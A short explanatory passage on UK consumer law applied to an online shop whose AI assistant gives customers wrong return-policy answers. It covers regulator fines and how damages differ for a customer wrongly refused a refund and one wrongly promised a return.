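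Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to sue. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices, with no exception for statements made by software. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban.

If the online shop's assistant misinformed both customers, the tribunal's approach to damages would treat them differently, because it aims to put people where they would have been without the misleading statement. The second customer, wrongly refused, would have received a refund, so the shop would owe the price of the item. The first customer, wrongly told that a return was allowed, had bought the item before asking and was never entitled to return it, so they would have lost only the postage. Many shops would pay the refund anyway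 to keep the customer. The assistant should not make that decision, but it can pass the conversation to staff with the policy, the purchase date and its own mistaken answer attached.
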